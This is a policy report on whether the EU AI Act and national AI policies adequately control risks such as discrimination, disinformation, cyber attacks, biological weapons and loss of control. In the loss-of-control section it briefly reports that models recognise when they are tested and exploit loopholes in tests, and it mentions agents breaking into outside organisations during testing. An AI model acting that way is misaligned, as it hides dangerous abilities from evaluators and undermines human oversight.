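# Are the EU AI Act and national AI policies adequate to control the risks of advanced AI?

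## The question and the rules it is asked of

The Artificial Intelligence Act, or AI Act, is a European Union law on the making, selling and use of artificial intelligence. It came into force on 1 August 2024 and applies directly in every member state. The European Commission's public guide, *AI Act*, describes it as the world's first comprehensive legal framework on AI. Member states appoint the authorities that enforce much of the Act, and many governments inside and outside the EU have AI strategies or laws of their own. Politicians ask technology assessment bodies, among other specialised advisers, whether all these rules can control the risks of the most capable AI.

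### Why parliaments ask for technology assessments

A technology assessment body is a publicly funded institute that advises a parliament or government on the effects of new technology. According to *Technology Assessment*, a short history from the International Association for Impact Assessment, Joe Coates first formally defined the field in 1976. He described it as a class of policy studies that examine the effects on society when a technology arrives, spreads or changes, especially those that are "unintended, indirect, or delayed".

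The US Congress set up its Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to serve as an "early warning" facility, according to *Taking Stock of TA in Europe and Abroad*. Members of parliament in western and northern Europe began to call for something similar in the 1970s and 1980s, amid fierce public disputes over nuclear energy and pollution. In *Technology Assessment for Parliaments*, Bütschi and Almeida (2016) attribute this demand to a need for credible analysis that lobbyists and interest groups had not shaped.

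Parliamentary technology assessment bodies take several forms, according to *The European Parliamentary Technology Assessment Network* by EPTA, the association that links them. In France, members of parliament carry out the assessments themselves, with support from staff. The British office is inside Parliament. The Dutch Rathenau Instituut is separate from both government and parliament. EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions* records that the education ministry founded it in 1986 by a decree that guarantees its autonomy. It advises both Dutch chambers and the European Parliament, on request and on its own initiative, according to its *About us*.

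A law on a new technology suits this kind of study because of a timing problem known as the Collingridge dilemma. Early on, nobody can foresee a technology's effects well enough to write good rules for it. By the time the effects are plain, the technology is in wide use and hard to change. EU legislators faced both problems with AI, since they drafted most of the Act before chatbots became popular and had to rework it afterwards. Assessors also have to study AI while it is changing. EPTA's *What is Technology Assessment?* includes among its new projects a German study of AI agents, systems that pursue a goal through many actions with little human supervision.

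Advice from parliamentary technology assessment offices is not binding. Bütschi and Almeida warn that political bargaining can drown it out, and that politicians may pick the findings that support their existing positions. Scientific work is also slower than politics, where issues can arise without warning and need an immediate response. The US Congress closed its own Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, in a round of budget cuts and bargaining.

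### What the Act regulates

The Commission proposed the Act on 21 April 2021. The Act's legal basis is mainly the EU's power to harmonise the single market. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) describes the final text as a hybrid, mostly product safety law with some protection of fundamental rights built in. The product is the AI system, meaning the finished software that people use. The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the Act's definitions, defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. Controlling a risk in this sense means lowering its probability or its severity, and some risk will usually remain.

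The original design sorts AI systems by use, into four levels.

Prohibited uses are at the top. The Commission counts nine, including social scoring, harmful manipulation, emotion recognition at work and in schools, and the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. A company that breaks a prohibition risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

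The Act allows high-risk uses under strict conditions. These uses include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or rates a person's credit, and AI safety components in transport networks and surgical robots. Most of the Act's substantive provisions concern this risk level. The requirements address faults such as bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy and vulnerability to attack, and providers must run risk management and quality management to meet them.

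The next tier down carries transparency duties. Chatbots must identify themselves as machines, deepfakes must be labelled, and generated content must carry marks that other software can detect. Breaches can cost up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Act creates no specific obligations for everything else, which the Commission takes to be most AI.

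This scheme depends on knowing what a system will be used for. A general-purpose AI model, which can do many different tasks and which developers can build into many systems, has no single known use. The same model may draft a letter, write a computer program and rank job applicants. As Gstrein and colleagues point out, such a model does not readily fit any of the four levels, and the 2021 proposal had no chapter for it. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and by January it had an estimated 100 million monthly users. Legislators were already well into the bill and had to decide how to treat the kind of model behind it. The European Parliament's draft of June 2023 was the first to take full account of such models. They were among the most disputed subjects in the negotiations with the member states, which ended in a compromise on 8 December 2023 after a 36-hour session. Parliament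 approved the text in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions.

The outcome is a separate chapter that regulates the model itself, however it is later used. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used in training. Providers of the most capable models must also deal with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to those models. The law identifies these models chiefly by the amount of computing used to train them. The Commission's examples of systemic risk include chemical and biological incidents, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control, where an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily stop it.

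One part of the Act regulates AI according to its use and the other regulates the models themselves, so a hazard outside the scope of one part may still fall under the other.

### Who has duties, and to whom they answer

Most duties under the Act fall on the provider. The legal definition, as reproduced by the Bundesnetzagentur, which coordinates supervision of the Act in Germany, is a person or body that develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, whether for money or free of charge. A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes such as asking a chatbot for a recipe at home. A company that trains a model and sells a recruitment tool built on it is therefore the provider of both, and an employer who buys the tool and uses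 it is its deployer.

Most of a provider's duties begin when it places a model or system on the market. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* defines this as the *first* making available of the model or system on the Union market. The word "first" matters because companies train and test their models, and may use them internally, for some time before any customer sees them.

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models and can request documents, evaluate models, demand corrections and issue fines. National authorities supervise most other AI systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, changed this division of responsibility. When the same provider or corporate group makes both a general-purpose model and a system built on it, the AI Office now generally supervises the system too, with exceptions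 for some sectors that have their own supervisors.

Providers of general-purpose models can use the voluntary 2025 Code of Practice to show that they comply. The recitals to the Omnibus state that such codes have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption of conformity, so signing one does not automatically make a provider compliant. A provider may still rely on a code that has been officially assessed as adequate. The Code of Practice is easily confused with a separate code on marking AI-generated content, which had more than 180 signatories when the Commission published its first list in the summer of 2026.

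### The timetable

The Act's duties start in stages. These are the main dates after the Omnibus. Most of them are in Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, a lawyers' summary from November 2026.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight prohibitions apply |
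| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models apply |
| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers over those providers begin; transparency duties apply |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material, applies; the marking duty reaches older generative systems |
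| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules apply to listed uses such as hiring, credit and education |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules apply to AI in regulated products such as medical devices, toys and lifts |

For a year, the Commission could not punish providers of general-purpose models for breaking their legal duties. The dates for high-risk systems, which the Omnibus postponed from the original general date of 2 August 2026, apply mainly to new products. A system on the market before the relevant date falls under the high-risk rules only if its provider later changes the design significantly, though systems for public authorities are treated separately. Because the recitals apply this test to each type and model, a provider may keep selling copies of an unchanged older system after the deadline.

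### What "adequate" means

A set of rules is adequate for a particular hazard if it passes six checks.

1. *The law names the hazard*, either directly or under some wider heading that plainly includes it.
2. *The model or system is in scope.* Definitions and thresholds settle this, and a dangerous model can fall on the wrong side of them.
3. *The duty applies in time.* Its legal start date must have passed, and it must also take hold before the harm can happen. A duty that begins at release does little about an accident during testing.
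4. *The duty is strong enough.* A company can document a danger thoroughly and leave it as large as before.
5. *Authorities can enforce it.* They need legal powers, and they need people who can examine a frontier model. The evaluation unit had 36 staff in the week before the new powers began, as Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.
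6. *Legislators can change the rules in time*, as new hazards appear or old rules turn out not to work.

The Act may be adequate for one hazard and inadequate for another, so a single yes or no for the whole Act would hide important differences. The same checks work for national laws.

Software that ranks job applicants shows how a rule can cover a hazard before it takes effect. The Act plainly covers discrimination in hiring, and this software is in scope. The Commission's draft guidance reads that scope broadly. According to Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026), a tool may count as high-risk even where a human formally makes the final decision, because what matters is the tool's actual influence. Yet the high-risk duties start only on 2 December 2027. They will not help an applicant whom a biased tool rejects in December 2026, though data protection or equality law may.

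A failure at any of the first five checks leaves one of three kinds of gap, each with a different remedy. If no rule covers the hazard, legislators have to write one. If a rule exists but requires too little or, as with the hiring tool, starts too late, they have to amend it. If the rule is sound but nobody enforces it, a new law would add little, because what is missing is staff, money or political will. The sixth check determines how long a missing or weak rule stays that way.

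"Nudification" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude, show why the distinction between a missing rule and an unenforced one needs care. The AI Act of 2024 did not specifically prohibit them, but the Commission had some scope to act under other EU law. In January 2026 it opened an investigation into the platform X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, over sexualised images linked to X's AI tool Grok. A specific ban followed on 2 December 2026. It covers systems meant for the purpose and, as William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains, general image tools that foreseeably and reproducibly produce such pictures and lack adequate safeguards. National authorities and the AI Office share enforcement, and victims can complain to them or go directly to court, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual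 AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). It is too early to tell whether the ban will be enforced.

People who have studied or negotiated these rules disagree about whether they are adequate. Some think the rules are too weak for what AI can do. The Rathenau Instituut's *Generative AI* (2024) leaned towards this view, doubting that existing and planned policies, including the draft Act, would cope. Others think the rules are sufficient if authorities enforce them. Gstrein and colleagues are close to this view, arguing that the Act's success depends on enforcement, cooperation and the EU's ability to adapt. Still others think the rules are too heavy. The European Parliament and Council partly agreed in 2026, calling the compliance burden "heavier than expected", but they blamed delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities, and kept the Act's aims.

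## Which risks the rules should cover

Whether the AI Act is adequate depends largely on which harms it is expected to prevent. European technology assessment bodies have mostly listed harms that people already suffer or soon could, such as discrimination and disinformation. An international group of scientists has focused on dangers from the most capable models, such as help with making biological weapons. Together they list eleven hazards: discrimination, loss of privacy, disinformation and manipulation, copying of protected works, market power, harm to workers, environmental burden, emotional dependence on chatbots, cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control over AI.

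### Harms to public values

The Dutch Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations asked the Rathenau Instituut for a quick survey of generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video on request. The institute published it in Dutch in December 2023 and in English in March 2024. Its researchers reviewed the literature, interviewed eight experts in fields such as ethics, AI and competition law, and held a workshop with policy officials. They looked for threats to "public values", things a society considers important enough to protect systematically, and grouped them under safety, human-centredness and justice.

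Safety includes privacy, discrimination and reliability. A model may hold personal information from its training data and disclose it to users, and OpenAI had admitted that it could not yet delete or correct such information on request. Copying someone's voice required about two minutes of recording in 2021 but only a few seconds by the time of the survey. On discrimination, the institute concluded that nobody could yet make a large model free of bias, because careful cleaning of training data worked only on much smaller datasets. It counted false answers as a reliability problem, along with deliberate misuse such as writing malicious software or asking for advice on bombs and dangerous chemicals. It gave these only a few sentences, but noted that users often got round the safeguards.

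Human-centredness concerns the way people learn and live together. Students who let a chatbot write their essays may never learn to write them. Lonely people may grow attached to a companion chatbot that is always available and patient. Snapchat's chatbot had offered to meet children in person, though this behaviour has since changed. The institute had more questions than findings about these risks. For instance, it asked whether a chatbot that imitates a dead relative would help someone grieve.

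Justice is about who benefits from the technology and who bears its burdens. Writers and artists supplied the works the models depend on, often without knowing it. Training GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, took 1,287 megawatt-hours of electricity, and one study estimated that a conversation of 20 to 50 replies uses about half a litre of cooling water. Developers also hire people, often in low-wage countries, to read hateful and obscene material so that the models will not repeat it. The institute was less alarmed about employment, citing the International Labour Organisation, which expected AI to take over some of the tasks in most affected jobs and leave the rest to people.

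The Rathenau Instituut also saw a threat to democracy. Disinformation had become cheap to produce. By March 2024, the watchdog NewsGuard had counted 739 AI-generated news sites with little or no human oversight. A handful of companies decided how models were built, who could use them and at what price, and schools, hospitals and newspapers were coming to depend on those decisions. Many universities could not afford to train a large model, and had too little access to the companies' models to check the companies' claims about them.

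Other parliamentary advisers named many of the same harms. Fifteen bodies contributed to EPTA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence. Opportunities, Risks and Policy Challenges* (2023), which covered democracy, health, education and work. Its general concerns included high energy use, copyright, and the concentration of the technology in a few firms. EPTA members also asked members of parliament six questions. The politicians said generative AI brought both opportunities and risks, but on democracy they spoke mostly of dangers, above all disinformation. Their answers on jobs were more balanced. Nineteen bodies, including some from the United States and Japan, contributed to EPTA's *Artificial Intelligence and Democracy* (2024), a narrower study of political campaigns, the public sector and democratic control of AI.

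The Austrian Parliament commissioned a study from the Institute of Technology Assessment (ITA), which summarised it in *Generative AI – a new technology with opportunities and risks for democracy* (2025). ITA was especially worried about microtargeting, in which a campaign fits its messages to each voter's profile and may sway an election without anyone noticing. It proposed a general ban on using AI for this. The other risks it named were cybercrime, the consumption of water, energy and land, and unethical working conditions.

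The German Bundestag's technology assessment office, TAB, began a study of language models in early 2023 and by the end of 2025 was writing about its own use of them. In *Generative AI and parliamentary TA*, Riousset, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) warned that AI could narrow the range of perspectives in policy advice and make advisers dependent on companies with commercial interests. Such dependence would affect the ability of offices like TAB to study those companies' market power.

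These bodies largely agree, but they work together in EPTA and have contributed to the same reports, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had investigated separately and reached the same conclusions.

### Where the Dutch assessors expected the law to fail

The Rathenau Instituut saw a "real possibility" that existing and planned policies would be inadequate in five fields: discrimination, safety and security, disinformation, competition, and the exploitation of workers. It acknowledged that it had not analysed the policies comprehensively, because too many laws were relevant. Its warning is an informed judgement about which fields to examine, and it recommended that the government do the full evaluation.

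The draft AI Act required providers of high-risk systems to check them against a range of requirements before release, and allowed authorities to take a failing product off the market. The institute wrote that this could in theory give society the controls it needed, but expected three practical problems.

- *Expertise.* Most providers and users of these systems knew too little about human rights to judge whether a product respected them, yet the draft would leave many providers to assess their own.
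- *Enforcement.* There would be a great many providers to supervise, and authorities for data protection, competition and product safety would have to coordinate their work.
- *Open norms.* Product safety law usually relies on things that an inspector can measure, such as the radiation from a smartphone. Human rights requirements have no such limits. Several methods exist for detecting bias, each with a different idea of what is fair, and the law did not settle how much remaining discrimination was acceptable, or to whom.

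The institute considered open norms the more fundamental problem. It expected standards organisations and courts to decide what such norms mean in practice, and urged politicians and citizens to stay involved. The delays in technical standards that legislators complained of in 2026 confirmed part of this concern.

The institute saw a permit system as one way to strengthen the Act. A supervisor would have to approve a product before its release, so the company could no longer rely on its own assessment. A milder version would require companies to consult the supervisor first about applications with a large impact, as EU data protection law already does for some uses of personal data.

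Permits were an option for one law. For government policy as a whole, the institute recommended five courses of action:

1. Make it possible to take harmful applications off the market.
2. Make legal frameworks fit for the future, including those on data protection, copyright and competition.
3. Invest in international AI policy, because the main developers operate across borders.
4. Set an ambitious agenda for socially responsible AI, for example by funding public alternatives. The Dutch government had already put €13.5 million into a language model called GPT-NL.
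5. Encourage public debate on whether generative AI is desirable.

In the Rathenau Instituut's *Risks of generative AI necessitate restraint in use*, research coordinator Linda Kool pointed out that policies take time to have an effect. Until then, she said, all citizens and organisations would have to decide for themselves whether they could use generative AI responsibly.

The institute wrote most of this before negotiators agreed on the final Act in December 2023, then added some remarks on the agreement. It noted the new duties for the most capable models, but thought it was still unclear which risks those duties would not cover.

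### Dangers from the most capable models

After a 2023 summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, governments set up a regular scientific review of the subject. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, with advice from nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations, including the EU. This edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), covers only "emerging risks" at the frontier of what AI can do, while the first also dealt with bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. Bengio, Clare and colleagues narrowed the scope to complement other assessments, such as the work of a new United Nations panel, not because they thought the omitted subjects unimportant. They also use "systemic risks" differently from the AI Act, to mean the effects of widespread use, such as lost jobs.

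The evidence is strongest for cyber attacks. In the final of a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, an AI system working alone found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software. In November 2025 an AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models for 80–90% of the work of a break-in, with people involved only at critical decisions. Bengio and colleagues knew of no real attack that AI had carried out entirely by itself, but they wrote before the 2026 incidents in which AI agents being tested broke into outside organisations. They were also unsure whether AI had made attacks more frequent, because better detection would also raise the number of recorded attacks. Defenders can use the same abilities to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them.

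Scientists know more about the biological weapons knowledge in AI models than about what an attacker could do with it. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon.

The most direct way to test whether AI helps people make weapons is an uplift study, which compares people who have an AI model with people who have only the internet. Testing this with real weapons could break national security laws or international treaties, so researchers set harmless tasks instead, such as growing low-risk bacteria. According to Bengio and colleagues, early studies found little or no benefit from AI, but they had few participants and tested weaker models. A later study found that systems without safeguards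 helped substantially. An attacker would still need equipment, regulated materials and practical skill.

Specialised biological AI tools pose a separate risk because some can design toxins as well as proteins for new medicines. In one survey of 375 such tools, only 3% had any safeguards. More recently, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cited an international expert warning that better AI is lowering the expertise needed to misuse biology.

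Loss of control is the most disputed of the three. Some experts consider it implausible, and others think it could end in human extinction. Bengio and colleagues define it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with regaining control extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, a system would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to do so, and a setting that allowed it. They judged that existing systems lacked the necessary abilities but showed early signs of them. Models increasingly recognised when they were being tested and found loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed. Legislators may also want to prevent episodes that this strict definition excludes, such as one in which people regain control after a few days.

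The scientists also had data on some harms that the assessment bodies raised. In one experiment, talking to an AI system shifted people's beliefs about the answers to trivia questions by 17 percentage points, compared with 9 when they talked to another person. The effect is much less clear outside the laboratory. AI companies that investigated covert influence campaigns found little sign that people shared the material widely, and only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media was AI-generated.

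Companion chatbots had tens of millions of users, a small share of whom showed signs of greater loneliness and less contact with others. Some users had taken their own lives after long exchanges with chatbots, and investigations were continuing. Early studies found no overall effect on employment, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing.

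### How far the evidence goes

These assessments can show that a harm has occurred or explain how it might, but they are much less useful for estimating how likely it is. They are mostly qualitative, whereas the Act defines risk partly by probability. Bengio and colleagues state that including a risk does not imply that it is likely, severe or in need of new policy. They report that expert opinion on the likelihood of loss of control varies widely. Legislators cannot work out from these assessments how much effort each hazard deserves.

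Nobody has good totals even for the harms that are clearly happening. Companies and individuals who fall for voice-cloning scams often keep quiet out of embarrassment. Researchers have to rely on databases of reported incidents, which over-represent harms that someone notices. A deepfake of a politician will probably be reported, but a person refused credit by a biased system may never learn why.

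The evidence also goes out of date quickly. Bengio and colleagues used studies published before December 2025. An early update to the previous edition of their report had already come out because, as Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, a single annual report could not keep up. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* draws on incident records up to August 2026 and rates crime and other misuse, false information, and failures in critical systems as the risks already most visible in practice.

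Legislators therefore face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may put ineffective measures into law, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, the harm may happen before they act. People who think the rules are too strict can point to the risk of ineffective laws, and to the good uses of AI that restrictions can prevent. For example, a model that refuses all questions about hacking is less useful to those who defend hospitals and power grids. People who want stricter rules can point to the risk of waiting, especially for harms that nobody could reverse.

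### Two verdicts on the same law

Suppose two people examine the AI Act as it stands in December 2026. One is mainly worried about biological weapons, cyber attacks and loss of control, and the other about discrimination and the power of large companies.

The first will find all three hazards among the Commission's examples of systemic risk, with duties that the Commission can already enforce. The remaining question is whether those duties begin early enough and are strict enough. The second will find detailed rules on discrimination in hiring and credit, but those rules have not yet taken effect. The AI Act may not be the right law for dealing with market power. The Rathenau Instituut discussed that problem mainly under competition law, and doubted that competition law was adequate either.

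The two people also need different remedies. The Rathenau Instituut's first recommendation was the power to remove harmful products from the market. That would work for a biased recruitment tool, which stops rejecting people once employers can no longer use it. It would do little about a dangerous open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can recall such a model after its release, and that its safeguards are easier to remove. If the model could help someone make a pathogen, the authorities would have to act before its release.

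Permits would provide an earlier check, but the supervisor would need an agreed standard of fairness for the recruitment tool and tests that reliably reveal dangerous abilities in the most capable models. Those tests are harder to run when a model can detect that it is being tested.

Experts disagree about which risks should come first. The Rathenau Instituut reported that some feared for the survival of humanity, while others thought this speculative and a distraction from harms already present. The Act has rules for both uses and models, so it does not require a choice between these concerns, but supervisors with few staff may still have to prioritize one.

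### The eleven hazards

The table shows who named each hazard and how good the evidence is. "Strong" means the harm, or the conduct behind it, has been documented repeatedly outside the laboratory. "Mixed" means some of the case is well documented but an important part is not. "Thin" means the case rests mainly on theory and laboratory tests. Fraud with cloned voices belongs under manipulation, and fake sexual images belong under loss of privacy. Plain error, such as a false medical answer, has no row of its own, although the Dutch and international assessors discuss it. The Act deals with such errors through accuracy requirements for high-risk systems.

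| Hazard | Named by | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Rathenau Instituut, EPTA | Strong that models produce biased output; little on how many people it harms |
| Loss of privacy | Rathenau Instituut, EPTA | Mixed: official investigations and many cases of fake sexual images, but no reliable totals |
| Disinformation and manipulation | Rathenau Instituut, EPTA, ITA, Bengio and colleagues | Mixed: clear effects in experiments and documented fraud; limited evidence of wide political influence |
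| Copying of protected works | Rathenau Instituut, EPTA | Mixed: training data very probably include protected works; whether this is lawful is a matter for the courts |
| Market power | Rathenau Instituut, EPTA | Mixed: a few firms plainly dominate; their effect on public institutions is harder to measure |
| Harm to workers | Rathenau Instituut, ITA, Bengio and colleagues | Mixed: documented bad conditions for people who review content; no overall loss of jobs in early studies |
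| Environmental burden | Rathenau Instituut, EPTA, ITA | Mixed: electricity figures for some models, but no standard method of measurement |
| Emotional dependence on chatbots | Rathenau Instituut, Bengio and colleagues | Mixed: signs of harm in a small share of users; cause often uncertain |
| Cyber attack | Rathenau Instituut (briefly), EPTA (briefly), ITA, Bengio and colleagues | Strong that attackers use AI; uncertain whether attacks have become more frequent |
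| Chemical and biological weapons | Rathenau Instituut (briefly), Bengio and colleagues | Mixed: high scores on tests of knowledge; few studies of practical help, with conflicting results |
| Loss of control | Rathenau Instituut (as a disputed risk), Bengio and colleagues | Thin for the most severe scenarios: early signs in tests and deep disagreement among experts |

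## Risks from particular uses: the AI Act's lists and other EU laws

The first eight of the eleven hazards, from discrimination to emotional dependence on chatbots, arise mostly from how companies make ordinary AI products and how people use them. The AI Act deals with these hazards mainly by listing uses. Article 5 lists the banned uses, Article 6 and two annexes determine which uses are high-risk, and Article 50 sets transparency duties for certain systems. A harmful use on none of the lists may still be illegal, because EU laws on data protection, online platforms, competition and copyright also apply to AI.

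### How the Act sorts uses

Article 5 prohibits specific uses of AI. The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* notes that police may not, in most cases, use AI to identify people in public places in real time. Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* lists serious crimes, terrorist threats and searches for missing people as the exceptions. Article 5 also includes the December 2026 ban on AI-generated sexual images.

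Article 6 classes an AI system as high-risk on grounds of either product safety or use. If an outside body must check a product under the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices and lifts, then AI that is the product or its safety component is high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight sensitive areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Only the listed uses within each area count, and the distinctions can be fine. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives the example of a bank whose software for scoring a person's credit is high-risk but whose software for assessing a company's accounts is not.

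A provider can exempt a system whose use is listed in Annex III if the system does no more than one of the following:

- carry out a narrow procedural task, such as finding duplicate documents;
- improve the result of work that a person has already finished;
- detect patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing a person's assessment unless someone properly reviews it;
- prepare for an assessment, for instance by indexing files.

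The European Commission reads these exemptions narrowly. Software that files visa documents into fixed folders may qualify, but not if it also labels them "useful" or "less useful". Systems that profile people never qualify. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate someone's performance, reliability, health or similar characteristics. The provider decides whether its system qualifies, though authorities can check.

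Article 50 applies to some systems whatever their risk level. Besides the duties on chatbots, deepfakes and generated content, it requires anyone who uses emotion recognition to inform the people exposed to it. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Transparency* gives the example of a customer service line that analyses callers' moods. Article 5 generally prohibits employers from using the same technology on their staff.

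### The provider's intended purpose

Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its "intended purpose", which is the use the provider has in mind, as shown by its instructions, advertising, sales materials and technical documents. The law has to work this way if providers are to check their systems before selling them, because at that point there is no customer behaviour to examine. A use outside the intended purpose counts as misuse, even if the provider could have foreseen it, and does not make the system high-risk.

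A provider could therefore avoid the rules by leaving sensitive uses out of its documents. The European Commission tries to prevent this in its draft guidelines. If a company presents a system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the system's purpose. Forbidding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the company's examples or advertising promote it.

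The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as a presumption that widely marketed multi-purpose systems are high-risk, and warns that it may set a demanding standard. Many providers advertise their products for recruitment, legal research and public administration. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle whether the Commission's reading is correct. If it is, a chatbot that most customers use to draft letters could need the full set of high-risk checks, which supports the complaint that the rules are too heavy. If it is not, companies could avoid those checks with careful wording.

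### A chatbot that ranks job applicants

Suppose the high-risk rules already apply, as they will from December 2027, and an employer receives 300 applications for a job. A recruiter uploads the CVs to a general chatbot the employer already pays for and asks for a ranking.

1. The first list to check is Article 5. Ranking applicants by their qualifications is not a prohibited practice, so the Act does not ban it.
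2. Annex III lists AI for recruitment and selection, including the analysis and filtering of applications. Ranking CVs is a clear case.
3. None of the exemptions helps. A ranking is a judgement about the applicants, which goes beyond procedure or preparation, and evaluating people from their personal data is profiling. It makes no difference that the recruiter takes the final decision.
4. The use is therefore high-risk, and somebody must carry the provider's duties. Who that is depends on how the chatbot company presented its product.

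According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, which reproduces the text as amended in July 2026, anyone who changes the intended purpose of a system after it has been sold, making it high-risk, takes over the provider's duties. The original company is no longer the provider of that system, but it must normally help the new provider by handing over technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failures, and giving access for testing. It does not have to help if it clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

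| How the company presented the chatbot | Provider of the high-risk system | Help the company owes under Article 25(2) |
|---|---|---|
| For hiring, or for every kind of work without consistent exclusions | The chatbot company | None, because it has the provider's duties itself |
| Only for another purpose, such as customer service, without forbidding high-risk uses | The employer | Documents, known failures and access for testing |
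| For other purposes, while clearly forbidding high-risk uses | The employer | None |

The chain of responsibility is weakest in the last case. The employer must assess a system it did not build, without any right under this provision to learn how the system works or where it fails. The chatbot company has a good reason to forbid high-risk uses, because doing so spares it both the provider's duties and the duty to help. The rule has some merit, since a company that warns customers against a use should not be held responsible for those who ignore the warning, but it leaves rejected applicants no better protected.

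Another paragraph of Article 25 may partly fill this gap. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its components, including AI models, to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. It is unclear whether an employer could rely on this requirement against a supplier that had forbidden the use, and such a supplier would have little reason to sign.

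It is also unclear whether the employer has "modified" anything, since the recruiter only typed a request and changed no code. The Commission promised separate guidelines on Article 25, and the AI Office was still working on them in June 2026, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a study by the Brussels think tank CERRE. Even with a clear answer, the rule depends on the employer noticing that it has become a provider. A recruiter who uploads CVs to save time is unlikely to carry out a conformity assessment, the formal check that a system meets the Act's requirements.

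### How much discrimination is acceptable

Whoever becomes the provider must reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level, but the final Act still sets no figure for that level. The Rathenau Instituut had raised this problem of open norms in the draft. Teichmann notes that the Act relies on broad principles and on what the best available methods can achieve.

A limit is hard to set because common measures of fairness can conflict. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 60 of the men and 30 of the women have the necessary qualification. A tool that invites exactly those 90 people treats all qualified applicants alike, but invites men at twice the rate of women. A tool that invites 45 men and 45 women has equal rates, but it must turn away 15 qualified men and invite 15 women who lack the qualification. Courts can weigh such cases individually under equality law, asking for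 example whether the job really requires the qualification, but a provider has to choose a measure before any case arises.

CEN and CENELEC, the private organisations that write European technical standards, will make much of the choice. The Commission asked them in May 2023 to write standards for the Act. A company that follows an officially adopted standard is presumed to comply with the law. It may choose its own methods instead, but has to justify them, so most companies will probably follow the standard.

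In a 2025 paper for Germany's Weizenbaum Institute, *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act*, Berendt, Danos and colleagues object that this puts decisions about fundamental rights into private hands. Large companies can afford to send experts to the committees, while consumer groups and academics often attend only as observers. Neither the European Parliament nor the member states can veto a standard that the Commission has requested. While the Act was still under negotiation, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, similarly doubted that standards bodies had the expertise or legitimacy to interpret human rights law, though it based this on limited public information and the views of a few experts.

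The Act provides for an Advisory Forum that balances commercial and other interests. The Commission must consult it before requesting standards, but its advice is not binding. The Commission made its original request before the Act was in force, so the forum had no part in it. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the forum held its second meeting on 16 November 2026 and elected two chairs, one from a civil society organisation and one from an AI company.

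Bitkom, the German digital industry association, instead argued in *Creating Competitive AI Act Standards* that the standards were being written too slowly. It asked for a 24-month delay to the high-risk rules, and for standards that build on existing industry practice and cover only what the Act requires. Legislators postponed the rules for Annex III by 16 months. More public consultation would answer the Weizenbaum Institute's objection, but would probably delay the standards further.

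### Who checks the provider

In seven of the eight areas in Annex III, the provider checks its own system before release. In the eighth, biometrics, a provider that follows harmonised standards may choose between an internal check and an outside one. Annex I products such as lifts usually need an outside assessment because older product safety laws already require it, whereas software that decides who gets a job interview does not need one.

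Berendt and colleagues want independent audits for all high-risk systems, before release and again as the systems change. They also want a register of the results and a role for the people affected. Article 43(6) already allows the Commission to extend outside checks to the seven areas without a new law.

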